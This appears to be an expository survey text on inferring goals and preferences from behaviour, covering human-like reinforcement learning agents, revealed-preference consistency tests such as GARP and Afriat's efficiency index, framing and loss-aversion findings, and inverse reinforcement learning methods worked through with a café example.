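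Similar differences appear in other video games. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) note that AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes peaked at 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute, while people manage 600 at most. Its developers had to cap its speed to make the contest fair.

Work on walking suggests that a more realistic body produces more realistic movement. In *Optimizing Locomotion Controllers Using Biologically-Based Actuators and Objectives*, Wang, Hamner, Delp and Koltun (2012) gave simulated walkers eight muscles in each leg and searched for ways of walking that used little energy. The resulting movement was measurably more realistic than that of comparable simulations without these features, even though the researchers hadn't used recordings of people walking. The muscles and the cost of effort together produced this realism.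 Effort is partly a matter of goals, since a person who dislikes getting tired has a reward function that includes tiredness.

Ho and colleagues added a penalty of this kind to a game in which players collect yellow bananas and avoid blue ones. Their agents tended to shake from side to side and spin round, which people rarely do, perhaps because it is tiring. To measure shaking, the researchers counted reversals of direction over eight steps and divided by seven, the maximum possible. They subtracted this penalty and a similar one for spinning from the reward, but kept the weight on the penalties low until the agent was playing well.

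Eight people played 80 games for comparison. The agents still collected more than the people did, but they now hardly ever spun, and one version shook about as little as people do. The added penalties clearly produced the change. They covered only the two habits the researchers chose to penalise, so an agent could still behave strangely in other ways. In another game, where players had to search for a hidden platform, the penalties hurt performance because turning around was useful.

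Guo and colleagues tried to make agents more human-like without listing the unnatural actions in advance. Their agents controlled a simulated hand in four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball. One agent, which learned only by trial and error, had an average human-likeness score of −0.49, measured by dynamic time warping on the states it passed through. This means it moved less like a person than random motion does, even though it had a human-shaped hand and the same task as a person.

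The researchers then applied their method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ). They had 25 recordings of people for each task and used 90 per cent of them for training. From these they built a library of short action sequences, each up to nine actions long. The agent could choose only from this library, but it still learned by trial and error which sequence to use. Average likeness rose from −0.49 to 0.56. The hand and the task hadn't changed, so the human recordings must have been responsible.

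However, having to use the human library reduced the success rate of the most successful original agent from 68 per cent to 52 per cent. In the hammer task, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to 56 per cent. Some of the methods it lost were effective but ugly. For example, it had opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand. Guo and colleagues also tested an agent that only copied the people, and it succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Copying pieces of human movement and choosing among them to achieve the goal worked far better than copying whole behaviours.

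Human-like driving can appear without human data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, in traffic made up entirely of other trained agents. The resulting policy drove well among recorded human drivers and was realistic compared with them. Similar goals and a similar environment seem to have produced similar behaviour here. However, lanes, junctions and other cars leave a driver with few good options, whereas a hand can open a door in dozens of ways. The designers also chose what to reward, so some of their own knowledge of normal driving may have shaped the result.

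### Human-like behaviour without human goals

Maia is trained to predict the chess moves people make, so its training favours winning moves only where people play them. When a weak player would blunder, Maia should blunder too. It therefore plays more like a human than Stockfish does, although hardly any chess player shares its goal.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines how Maia-2 imitates weak players. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders when set to a low skill level but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and this hardly changed with the skill setting, so the network still encoded the threats when it played like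 a beginner who had missed them.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest skill settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The test favoured a high score, because they had picked positions that the model could already solve at a higher setting and trained the new layer on the correct answers. But most of the information needed for the better move must already have been in the network's internal activity. Some human beginners may also notice a threat and fail to act on it, but many surely don't see it. Humanlike errors in a model's play are therefore poor evidence that the model has human limits.

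*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a related study of Maia-3, likens the model's use of deeper layers at higher skill levels to the way people plan further ahead as they become more expert. However, using deeper layers of a network isn't the same as making a longer plan.

Centaur imitates people in many tasks besides chess. To build it, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They report in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature, that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did in nearly all the experiments.

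Critics doubt that predicting people's choices makes Centaur a model of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people typically recall about seven. It had learned what people choose in many experiments without acquiring their well-known memory limit. Inferring its goals calls for the same caution. If Centaur avoided risky gambles as often as people do, an observer might infer from its choices that it dislikes risk, but it was trained to predict the choices of people who do.

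### What players want besides the score

People rarely play only for the score, but most of these comparisons treat the score as the goal. Someone playing fast chess online may enjoy reckless attacks, or want to finish the game before their bus arrives. Paid participants in an Overcooked study may want to see what happens when they put plates all over the kitchen.

Matusch and colleagues compared agents with people in three Atari games and one Minecraft task, using 26 pairings of agent and game. Agents with higher scores tended to reach more of the same screens as people, with a correlation of 0.67. This overlap correlated more strongly, at 0.89, with how widely and evenly an agent's experience was spread over different screens, which fits the idea that people play partly to explore. The stronger correlation may also be partly a side effect of the overlap measure, since an agent that reaches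 more kinds of screen has more chances to reach the ones that people saw.

Stockfish and a club player could therefore play differently partly because the player has wishes that Stockfish lacks. So the chess results are only weak evidence against the claim that an agent with a person's whole reward function would act like that person, but they are strong evidence that sharing the official goal of the game isn't enough to make an agent act like a person. The self-play cooks are a cleaner case because their reward functions were identical. Their different habits show how much can depend on arbitrary choices between equally good conventions, although some cooks may also have learned less well than others.

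Learning history is the best supported of the other conditions that two agents might have to share. Learning from human data made agents more human-like in chess, in Diplomacy and in the hand tasks. But human data reflects people's tastes, limits and habits together, so we can't tell from these results which of them mattered. The walking simulations give some evidence that the body matters, and the weakened versions of Stockfish suggest that the kind of computing limit matters as well as its size. There is very little evidence about beliefs or the treatment of time. In chess, both players can see the whole board and a fast game ends within minutes, so there is little room for ignorance of the facts or for putting things off.

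## Checking whether choices fit any stable preference

Before asking what someone prefers, an observer can check whether any fixed preference could have produced their choices. The methods that Rawat and Rust survey for inferring preferences from choices over time assume that people maximise something. When a person divides a budget between several goods, as in shopping, economists can test that assumption without guessing what the person likes. They only need to assume that the person would rather have more of each good than less.

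### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

A man shops once a week at a stall that sells only bread and cheese. In the first week bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and he buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses, or (2, 4) for short. In the second week the prices have swapped, and he buys (4, 2).

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | He buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Week 2, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

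In week 1 he paid 10 for (2, 4) when he could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the other 2 on extra bread, so he must have strictly preferred (2, 4) to (4, 2). By the same reasoning, he must have strictly preferred (4, 2) to (2, 4) in week 2, so no fixed preference fits both weeks.

In general, a bundle xᵢ is "directly revealed preferred" to a bundle xⱼ if the person bought xᵢ when xⱼ cost no more:

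pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ pᵢ · xᵢ

Here pᵢ is the list of prices on occasion i, and p · x is the cost of a bundle. The preference is strict if xⱼ cost less. These comparisons can form chains, so someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveals one for A over C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of any length leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ cost at least as much as xⱼ on the occasion when the person bought xⱼ. The man breaks this rule, because (2, 4) cost only 8 in the week he paid 10 for (4, 2).

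Anyone who always buys the best bundle they can afford will satisfy the axiom. In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. If a finite list of choices satisfies the axiom, then there is at least one well-behaved utility function (here, a rule that gives each bundle a number, and a higher number when it contains more) for which every choice was the best one available. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a third condition that is equivalent to these two. There must be numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each per occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

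Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Uᵢ is how good the bundle xᵢ is, and λⱼ is how much an extra unit of money was worth to the person on occasion j. The inequality means that xᵢ can't be better than xⱼ by more than the value of the extra money it would have cost on occasion j. For the man at the stall, the two inequalities are

U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Checking hundreds of purchases this way is impractical by hand, but a computer can do it quickly.

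The axiom permits some odd-looking behaviour. Someone who buys two of each good when both cost 2, and one of each when both cost 1, satisfies it, even though they bought more when prices were high. Crawford and Pless (2026) point out in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* that the expensive shopping trip might have been for Thanksgiving dinner.

### How far choices are from passing

A person who breaks the axiom by a penny fails just as surely as one who breaks it by half their budget. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count xᵢ as preferred to xⱼ only if xⱼ cost no more than e times what the person actually spent. Lowering e removes comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. The index is the highest e at which the comparisons that remain don't contradict each other. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of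 such values.)

At the bread stall, the man spent 10 each week and the rejected bundle cost 8. If e is 0.9, the threshold is 9 and the rejected bundle costs less than that, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the threshold falls to 8. The bundle no longer costs less than the threshold, so the contradiction disappears. It returns at any higher e, so the index is 0.8. His choices fit a stable preference if we allow that he may have wasted up to a fifth of his money each week.

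Afriat's index depends only on the smallest gap in a contradiction. If (2, 4) had cost 9.5 in week 2 instead of 8, the index would have been 0.95, even though the man still passed up a saving of 2 in week 1. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, add up all the gaps instead. They imagine a trader who buys each bundle in the week it costs 8 and sells it to the man in the week he pays 10. The trader makes 4 on sales of 20, so the money pump index is 20 per cent. With the price of 9.5, the trader would make 2.5, or 12.5 per cent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) mentions another quirk of Afriat's index. Suppose (4, 2) had cost exactly 10 in week 1. The man would still fail the axiom, but any e below 1, however close, would remove that week's comparison, so he would score a perfect 1.

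Waste is only one possible explanation for a low score. The man may have had the same tastes in both weeks and shopped badly, or he may have shopped perfectly but changed his tastes in between. Crawford and Pless stress that these two explanations can't be distinguished from the purchases, a result they take from Polisson and Quah's *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024). A third possible explanation is that he can't tell similar bundles apart.

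### Tests on people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a budget experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between a blue account and a red one at an exchange rate that changed each round, which is like buying two goods at varying prices. At the end, a computer picked one round and one account at random and paid out the points placed in that account in that round.

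The efficiency index averaged 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. Choi and colleagues report that 269 people (22.8 per cent) never broke the axiom and that 534 (45.2 per cent) scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested but that does not follow from the theory.

Echenique and colleagues studied how 494 American households spent their own money on food, using two years of supermarket records grouped into four-week periods. They found that 396 households broke the axiom at least once, but the violations were usually small, with a typical money pump index of about 6 per cent. The data included shelf prices but only incomplete information on coupons, and a statistical test could not rule out that errors in the prices explained all the violations, though they acknowledge that this test is lenient.

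In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on the same 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China.

| Study | Data | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1,182 Dutch adults, 25 choices each | 0.88 |
| Echenique and colleagues | 494 US households, 26 four-week periods | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues, experiment | 1,055 Chinese shoppers, 22 choices each | 0.94 |
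| Chen and colleagues, supermarket | The same shoppers, 24 months of meat and vegetables | 0.95 |
| Crawford and Pless | 1,664 Danish households, about 129 shopping days each | 0.51 |

The Danish figure is very different from the others. Crawford and Pless take it to mean that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget. They argue that earlier studies hid inefficiency by adding up purchases over months and grouping products, whereas their own study looked at single barcodes on single days. More observations also give a person more chances to make inconsistent choices.

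The waste may be much smaller than that. On any given day a household buys about 8 of the nearly 500 products it buys in a year, so about 98 per cent of the prices were missing. Crawford and Pless filled them in with random draws from the prices they had observed for the same product. Daily data also make restocking look irrational, since a household that buys milk on Monday may want bread on Tuesday because it now has milk. Crawford and Pless reply that their model lets people aim for more satisfaction on some days than on others, but that doesn't cover a household that wants different things on different days. They also found slightly higher scores among people who reported stress or money worries, and argue that an artefact of the data wouldn't be related to people's feelings. This suggests that the scores contain some information about the shoppers, but not that half of the budget was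 wasted.

It is also unclear whether the index measures a general skill. In the Dutch experiment, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a decision-making ability that applies across many areas of life. But in the Chinese data, people's scores in the experiment were unrelated to their scores in the supermarket. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 302 other customers, scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41. So even if someone's choices fit a stable preference in one setting, their choices elsewhere may not.

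### When random choices pass

Suppose the man at the bread stall picked each week's bundle at a random point on his budget line. He would contradict himself only if he picked fewer than 3⅓ loaves in week 1 and fewer than 3⅓ cheeses in week 2. Each has a one in three chance, so he would fail one time in nine. He would pass the other eight times, so an observer would learn almost nothing from a pass.

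The test is harder to pass with more choices and easier with more goods. In the Dutch experiment, none of the 25,000 simulated random choosers got through all 25 rounds without breaking the axiom. Crawford and Tian calculated how often random choices would pass at price differences like those in American grocery data. With ten shopping trips, more than 90 per cent pass once there are nine goods. Even with fifty trips, 95 per cent pass once there are twenty goods. For two trips to contradict each other, the baskets must lean towards goods that were cheaper on the other trip, as the man's did when he bought mostly cheese in the week cheese was expensive. Random baskets often lean that way when there are two goods, but with twenty they usually contain a bit of everything.

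Researchers can make the test harder to pass by assuming more about preferences. With 24 goods and ten shopping trips, nearly all random choices pass the basic test. If researchers also assume that the goods fall into six separate groups of four, so that the amount of cheese someone has doesn't affect how they choose between apples and pears, at most 7 per cent pass. But someone who fails this stricter test may still have a stable preference that doesn't divide into those groups.

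Echenique and colleagues simulated random purchases on their households' budgets and found that only three or four of the 494 simulated households broke the axiom, compared with 396 real ones. Random spending happens to look orderly when there are many goods, which makes it a poor stand-in for irrational behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that real shoppers were worse than random in any useful sense.

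For a better comparison, Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled the person's own spending shares between rounds, 10,000 times, and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the 5 per cent significance level, 77 per cent of people passed this test in the experiment but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket, even though the average scores in the two settings were almost identical, at 0.941 and 0.946. An efficiency index is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what people choosing without any preference would have scored on the same budgets.

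### Features that shouldn't matter

These tests all compare choices made under similar conditions. Someone could pass them perfectly and still show different preferences if the experimenter reworded the options or asked them to price each option instead of choosing between them.

The best-known example of framing, the effect of describing the same options differently, comes from a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other students read that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, while the other gave a one in three chance that nobody would die. The outcomes were the same, but only 22 per cent chose the certain option.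 If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently depending on the wording.

Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2014 in a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. They found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original 1.13. In 2020 Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's earlier questions about monetary gambles with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They got the original result on 94 per cent of the items, though the effects were often weaker. These effects are real, but the first studies don't give reliable estimates of their size.

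Loss aversion is the tendency to give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Someone with that coefficient, and no other dislike of risk, would refuse an even chance of winning or losing 10 unless the possible win were raised to about 19.55. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a coefficient of 2.25 in 1992. Two earlier reviews covered by Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) found lower averages of 1.31 for financial gambles and 1.49 to 1.73 for choices between brands.

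Loss aversion can have much smaller practical effects than a coefficient of 2 would lead one to expect. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion*, presenting a bonus as money that workers could lose raised team productivity in one factory by about 1 per cent beyond the effect of the bonus. A similar scheme for teachers worked in one school year but not in the next.

Anchoring happens when an arbitrary number pulls people's answers towards it. In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy items such as wine and computer accessories at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered 57 to 107 per cent more than students with low ones. Yet both groups offered more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this "coherent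 arbitrariness", since people responded sensibly to differences in quality although the general level of their offers was arbitrary. An observer who saw only one group would have found its choices quite orderly.

Later work has separated anchoring of factual guesses from anchoring of valuations. In Klein and colleagues' project, anchors shifted guesses about facts, such as the distance between two cities, at least as much as in the original study. But Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of Ariely and colleagues' experiments on how people value experiences and found a much smaller effect. Anchors probably matter most when people have little idea what the answer is.

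Preference reversals are harder to explain away, because the same person gives both of the conflicting answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that this happened only because the researchers were psychologists or the stakes were imaginary, but they still found reversals when they ran their own version with real money in 1979. An observer who asks people for prices will therefore infer a different ranking from one who watches them choose.

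In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that an early version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, made more consistent budget choices than people, but that its consistency depended on the wording of the task.

### What a choice shows

Evidence that choices vary with their setting sharpens the dispute over whether preferences are more than patterns in choices. The economist Amartya Sen has criticised the view that they are only patterns for decades. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when another option would leave them better off, like the woman who walked to the far café because it pays its staff properly.

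Sen later argued that sensible choices can look inconsistent because the menu matters. A polite guest takes nothing if there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. Her choices are consistent if "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, as they surely are for her. But redescribing options freely can make any choices look consistent, just as adding a term to the reward function after every counterexample can. The distinctions have to be ones that people plausibly care about, and the choices alone don't show which those are.

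Checking for consistency also doesn't catch false beliefs, which were a problem in the coffee walk example, because a person who keeps the same false belief can still choose consistently. In Hausman's example, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the choice-only view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economics explains and predicts choices, and that a utility function is just a compact description of those choices. Facts about brains or feelings can suggest new models but can't refute one, since the models make no claims about either. If people choose differently under different wordings, the economist needs a model that includes the wording. They also don't think economists should try to find out what makes people happy, as a therapist might. Their view,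 like Thoma's case for leaving the causes of choice unspecified, suits forecasting. But when a choice depends on the wording, their view leaves nothing more to learn about what the person wants.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) tried to keep welfare economics tied to choice even when a person's choices conflict. Under their criterion, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the wording or other irrelevant circumstances. Suppose someone picks the certain programme under one description of the disease and the gamble under the other, but never picks a third programme that saves nobody. The criterion ranks the first two programmes above the third but doesn't rank them against each other.

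*Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* tested Bernheim and Rangel's criterion on payment plans chosen by 102 students and on ten years of groceries bought by 1,193 single people. It usually left little doubt about which option to recommend, though a criterion like this could easily leave most questions open. The result is encouraging, but neither dataset was designed to include many changes of wording. Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst exclude choices made under conditions that impair judgement, such as misinformation. Identifying those choices requires evidence beyond the choices themselves.

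### Consistent choices can be bad ones

Someone in the Dutch experiment who put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds would get a perfect efficiency score, because a utility function that values only blue points fits these choices exactly. But the computer was equally likely to pay out either account. In a round where the whole budget bought either 40 blue points or 80 red ones, this person would take an even chance of 40 points over an even chance of 80. That choice seems to serve no purpose, whatever the person thinks about risk.

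Only 29 of the 1,182 participants did almost exactly this, but milder versions were common. To detect them, Choi and colleagues combined each person's 25 choices with their mirror images, which swapped the colours. Someone who cares only about the money and its probability should be as happy with a mirror image as with the original, so the 50 choices together should still be consistent. Adding the mirror images lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

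People can also be consistent because they follow a simple rule. A participant who finds the task confusing might always split the points equally, which looks exactly like an extreme dislike of risk. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the preference such a rule reveals may not be the person's true one. A shopper who buys the same useless vitamin pills every month because she believes they prevent colds would also pass a consistency test.

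## Recovering a reward function from observed actions

A consistency test can show that some fixed preference fits a person's choices, but a great many preferences usually fit them. To narrow these down, an observer needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. The observer can then compare possible reward functions by calculating how likely each one makes the person's actions.

### The steps, with one trip for coffee

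The observer first specifies the environment. The woman on the first corner can go into the near café or walk on to the far one, and both are sure to be open. This step is harder for other behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane. The video shows only part of what is happening and skips forward in time, and the relevant action may be a nudge of the controls or a nod. If a pilot reflexively hits back at an attacker, the observer also has to decide whether the blow counts as evidence about the pilot's values.

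The next step is to choose features, the things the reward may depend on. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Each φ measures one feature, such as the number of blocks walked, and each θ is a weight the observer wants to find. The observer can't find a weight for a feature they left out. If the woman goes to the far café to see her brother and no feature covers him, the observer will wrongly attribute her choice to the coffee.

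To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the observer already knows most of the weights. The near café is worth 4 to her and the walk there subtracts 1, which leaves 3. The walk to the far café subtracts 3, and the café itself is worth 4, 6 or 8. The observer starts out thinking these three values are equally likely.

Then comes the behavioural model, which is the observer's formula for the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most IRL algorithms use rather simple models, typically some form of noisy optimality. The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational or softmax, is the usual choice:

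P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. With β = 1, someone choosing between two options picks the better one 88 per cent of the time if it is better by 2, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is better by 5. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones, which seems roughly true of people.

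The observer can now compute the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action under each candidate reward function. If the far café is worth 8, its net reward after the walk is 5, compared with 3 for the near one, so she would choose the far café with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or about 0.88.

| Worth of far café | After the walk | Chance she chooses it | Posterior after one such choice | After two |
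|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The posterior is the observer's probability for each value after seeing what she did. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood and divides by the sum of these products. For the value 8, that is (⅓ × 0.88) / (⅓ × 0.12 + ⅓ × 0.50 + ⅓ × 0.88), or 0.59. After a second trip to the far café, the observer multiplies by the same likelihoods again. If she had gone to the near café the second time, the posterior would have been 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, with 6 the most probable value.

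With dozens of unknown weights, there are too many combinations to list. Many methods instead optimise, searching for the one set of weights that makes the observed actions most likely.

Finally, the observer should check how well the best candidate fits the data, because the posterior only compares the candidates on the list. Suppose she went to the far café on ten weekdays and the near one on ten weekend days. The value 6 is then much more probable than the other candidates, and it predicts an even split, which matches the overall total exactly. But it misses that her choice is perfectly predictable from whether it is a weekday. An observer would find this out by checking weekdays and weekends separately, and could then add the day of the week as a feature. Even a good fit on new data doesn't show that the inferred reward function is the right one, since several reward functions can predict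 the same behaviour equally well.

### Choosing β

As β goes to 0, the chance that she picks the far café goes to 0.5, however much it is worth to her. The three likelihoods become equal, and the posterior stays at one third each no matter how many trips the observer watches. At β = 0.1 the chances are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, so a single trip moves the posterior only to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. The observer would need to see 14 trips in a row to give the value 8 the support that two trips gave it at β = 1.

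A very large β causes the opposite problem. One trip to the far café almost completely rules out the value 4, and one later trip to the near café rules out 8. If she does value the far café at 8 but was distracted one morning, the observer becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer.

Researchers usually don't measure β. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers infer a reward function from people's comparisons of a model's outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice is to treat β as a fixed number that represents how noisy the feedback is overall. Because β appears only as a multiplier of value, fixing it also sets the scale of the inferred rewards.

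A single number, β, is a crude summary of how reliable someone is. A person might choose a sensible way to stack boxes but have shaky hands, so *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one β for choosing a strategy and another for carrying it out. People also attend to some features and neglect others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first learns from unguided demonstrations, then from new ones in which the demonstrator has been told to attend to features the first set left unclear. The model uses a different β for each set but the same reward function for both.

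### Maximum margin

The oldest IRL method assumes a perfect planner. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the policy's action in every state as action 1. The policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the chances of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows the policy. So the condition is that the policy's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

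A reward of zero everywhere always passes, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because then every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added two tie-breakers. They looked for rewards that make the policy's action clearly better than the next best one, and they preferred small rewards in few states:

maximise Σ [Q(s, a₁) − next best Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|

The first sum is the margin, λ is a penalty the researcher chooses, and a cap on the rewards stops the margin from growing without limit. Linear programming can solve this problem quickly.

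In the café case, suppose the woman always walks to the far café and only its worth, v, is unknown. Her behaviour fits any v of 6 or more, and the margin is v − 6. If λ is below 1, raising v adds more to the margin than to the penalty, so the method returns the cap. If λ is above 1, it returns 6. Her behaviour rules out only values below 6, and the researcher's choice of λ and the cap determines which of the remaining values the method returns.

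When the observer has records of journeys instead of a whole policy, the method works in rounds. Each round picks weights that make the recorded journeys score better than a collection of rival policies, finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. Ratliff and colleagues later required the person's behaviour to score better by a larger margin against policies that differ more from it.

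These methods all handle occasional mistakes badly. If she goes to the near café one day in ten, both choices are optimal only if v is 6, although she plainly favours the far one. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues made this criticism in 2010, arguing that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features always miss something the person cared about.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the café calculation to whole reward functions. They assumed that the person is trying to maximise reward, isn't exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. Each action then counts as a separate piece of evidence:

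P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))]

Here P(R) is the prior, the product runs over the observed actions, and Q* is the value of an action if the person behaves perfectly from then on.

The observer expresses background knowledge through the prior. A prior that peaks at zero suits problems where most states probably don't matter, while one with peaks at both ends suits problems where a few states are goals and the rest are mildly unpleasant. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method, applied to a complete optimal policy, gives the most probable reward function under one particular prior that peaks at zero. The method's penalty on large rewards is therefore equivalent to a prior belief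 about what people are likely to want.

Nobody can list every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled them with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts with a random reward function and computes the best policy for it. It then repeatedly tries a small change to the rewards, always keeping the change if it makes the function more probable and sometimes keeping it otherwise. After many steps, the functions visited form a sample from the posterior. A small change seldom alters the best policy by much, so the algorithm can update the old policy instead of planning from scratch.

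The experiments used simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent. One had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian estimates came closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and they led to less regret, which is the value lost by not following the best policy. Both agents were much simpler than people, but neither was noisily rational, as the method assumes, so the method tolerated some error in its assumptions.

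The posterior can also guide decisions. After one trip to the far café, that café's average worth is about 7, or 4 after accounting for the walk. A machine fetching the woman's coffee should therefore go there, even though the observer still gives a 41 per cent chance to values at which the near café is at least as good. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, in general, the best policy for the average reward function also has the lowest expected regret.

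### Maximum causal entropy

Suppose an observer knows how many cups the woman buys at each café and how many blocks she walks in an average week. If her reward is a weighted sum of these features, any policy with the same averages gives her the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng based their apprenticeship learning on this fact. But many policies have the same averages, and many sets of weights could explain those averages.

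Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of the matching policies, since it commits the observer to nothing beyond what the data require. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the method in full. It measures randomness by causal entropy:

H = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

This is zero for someone who always does the same thing in the same state, and largest for someone who picks every action equally often. Maximising it while matching the averages is a standard problem in calculus with constraints. The solution has one multiplier θ for each feature, and the multipliers turn out to act as reward weights:

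π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first line is the noisily rational model with β = 1. The other two are the soft Bellman equation, in which V is a "soft" maximum of the Q values rather than the largest one, as in the ordinary version. The soft maximum is slightly higher when there are several good options. For general β, V becomes (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ).

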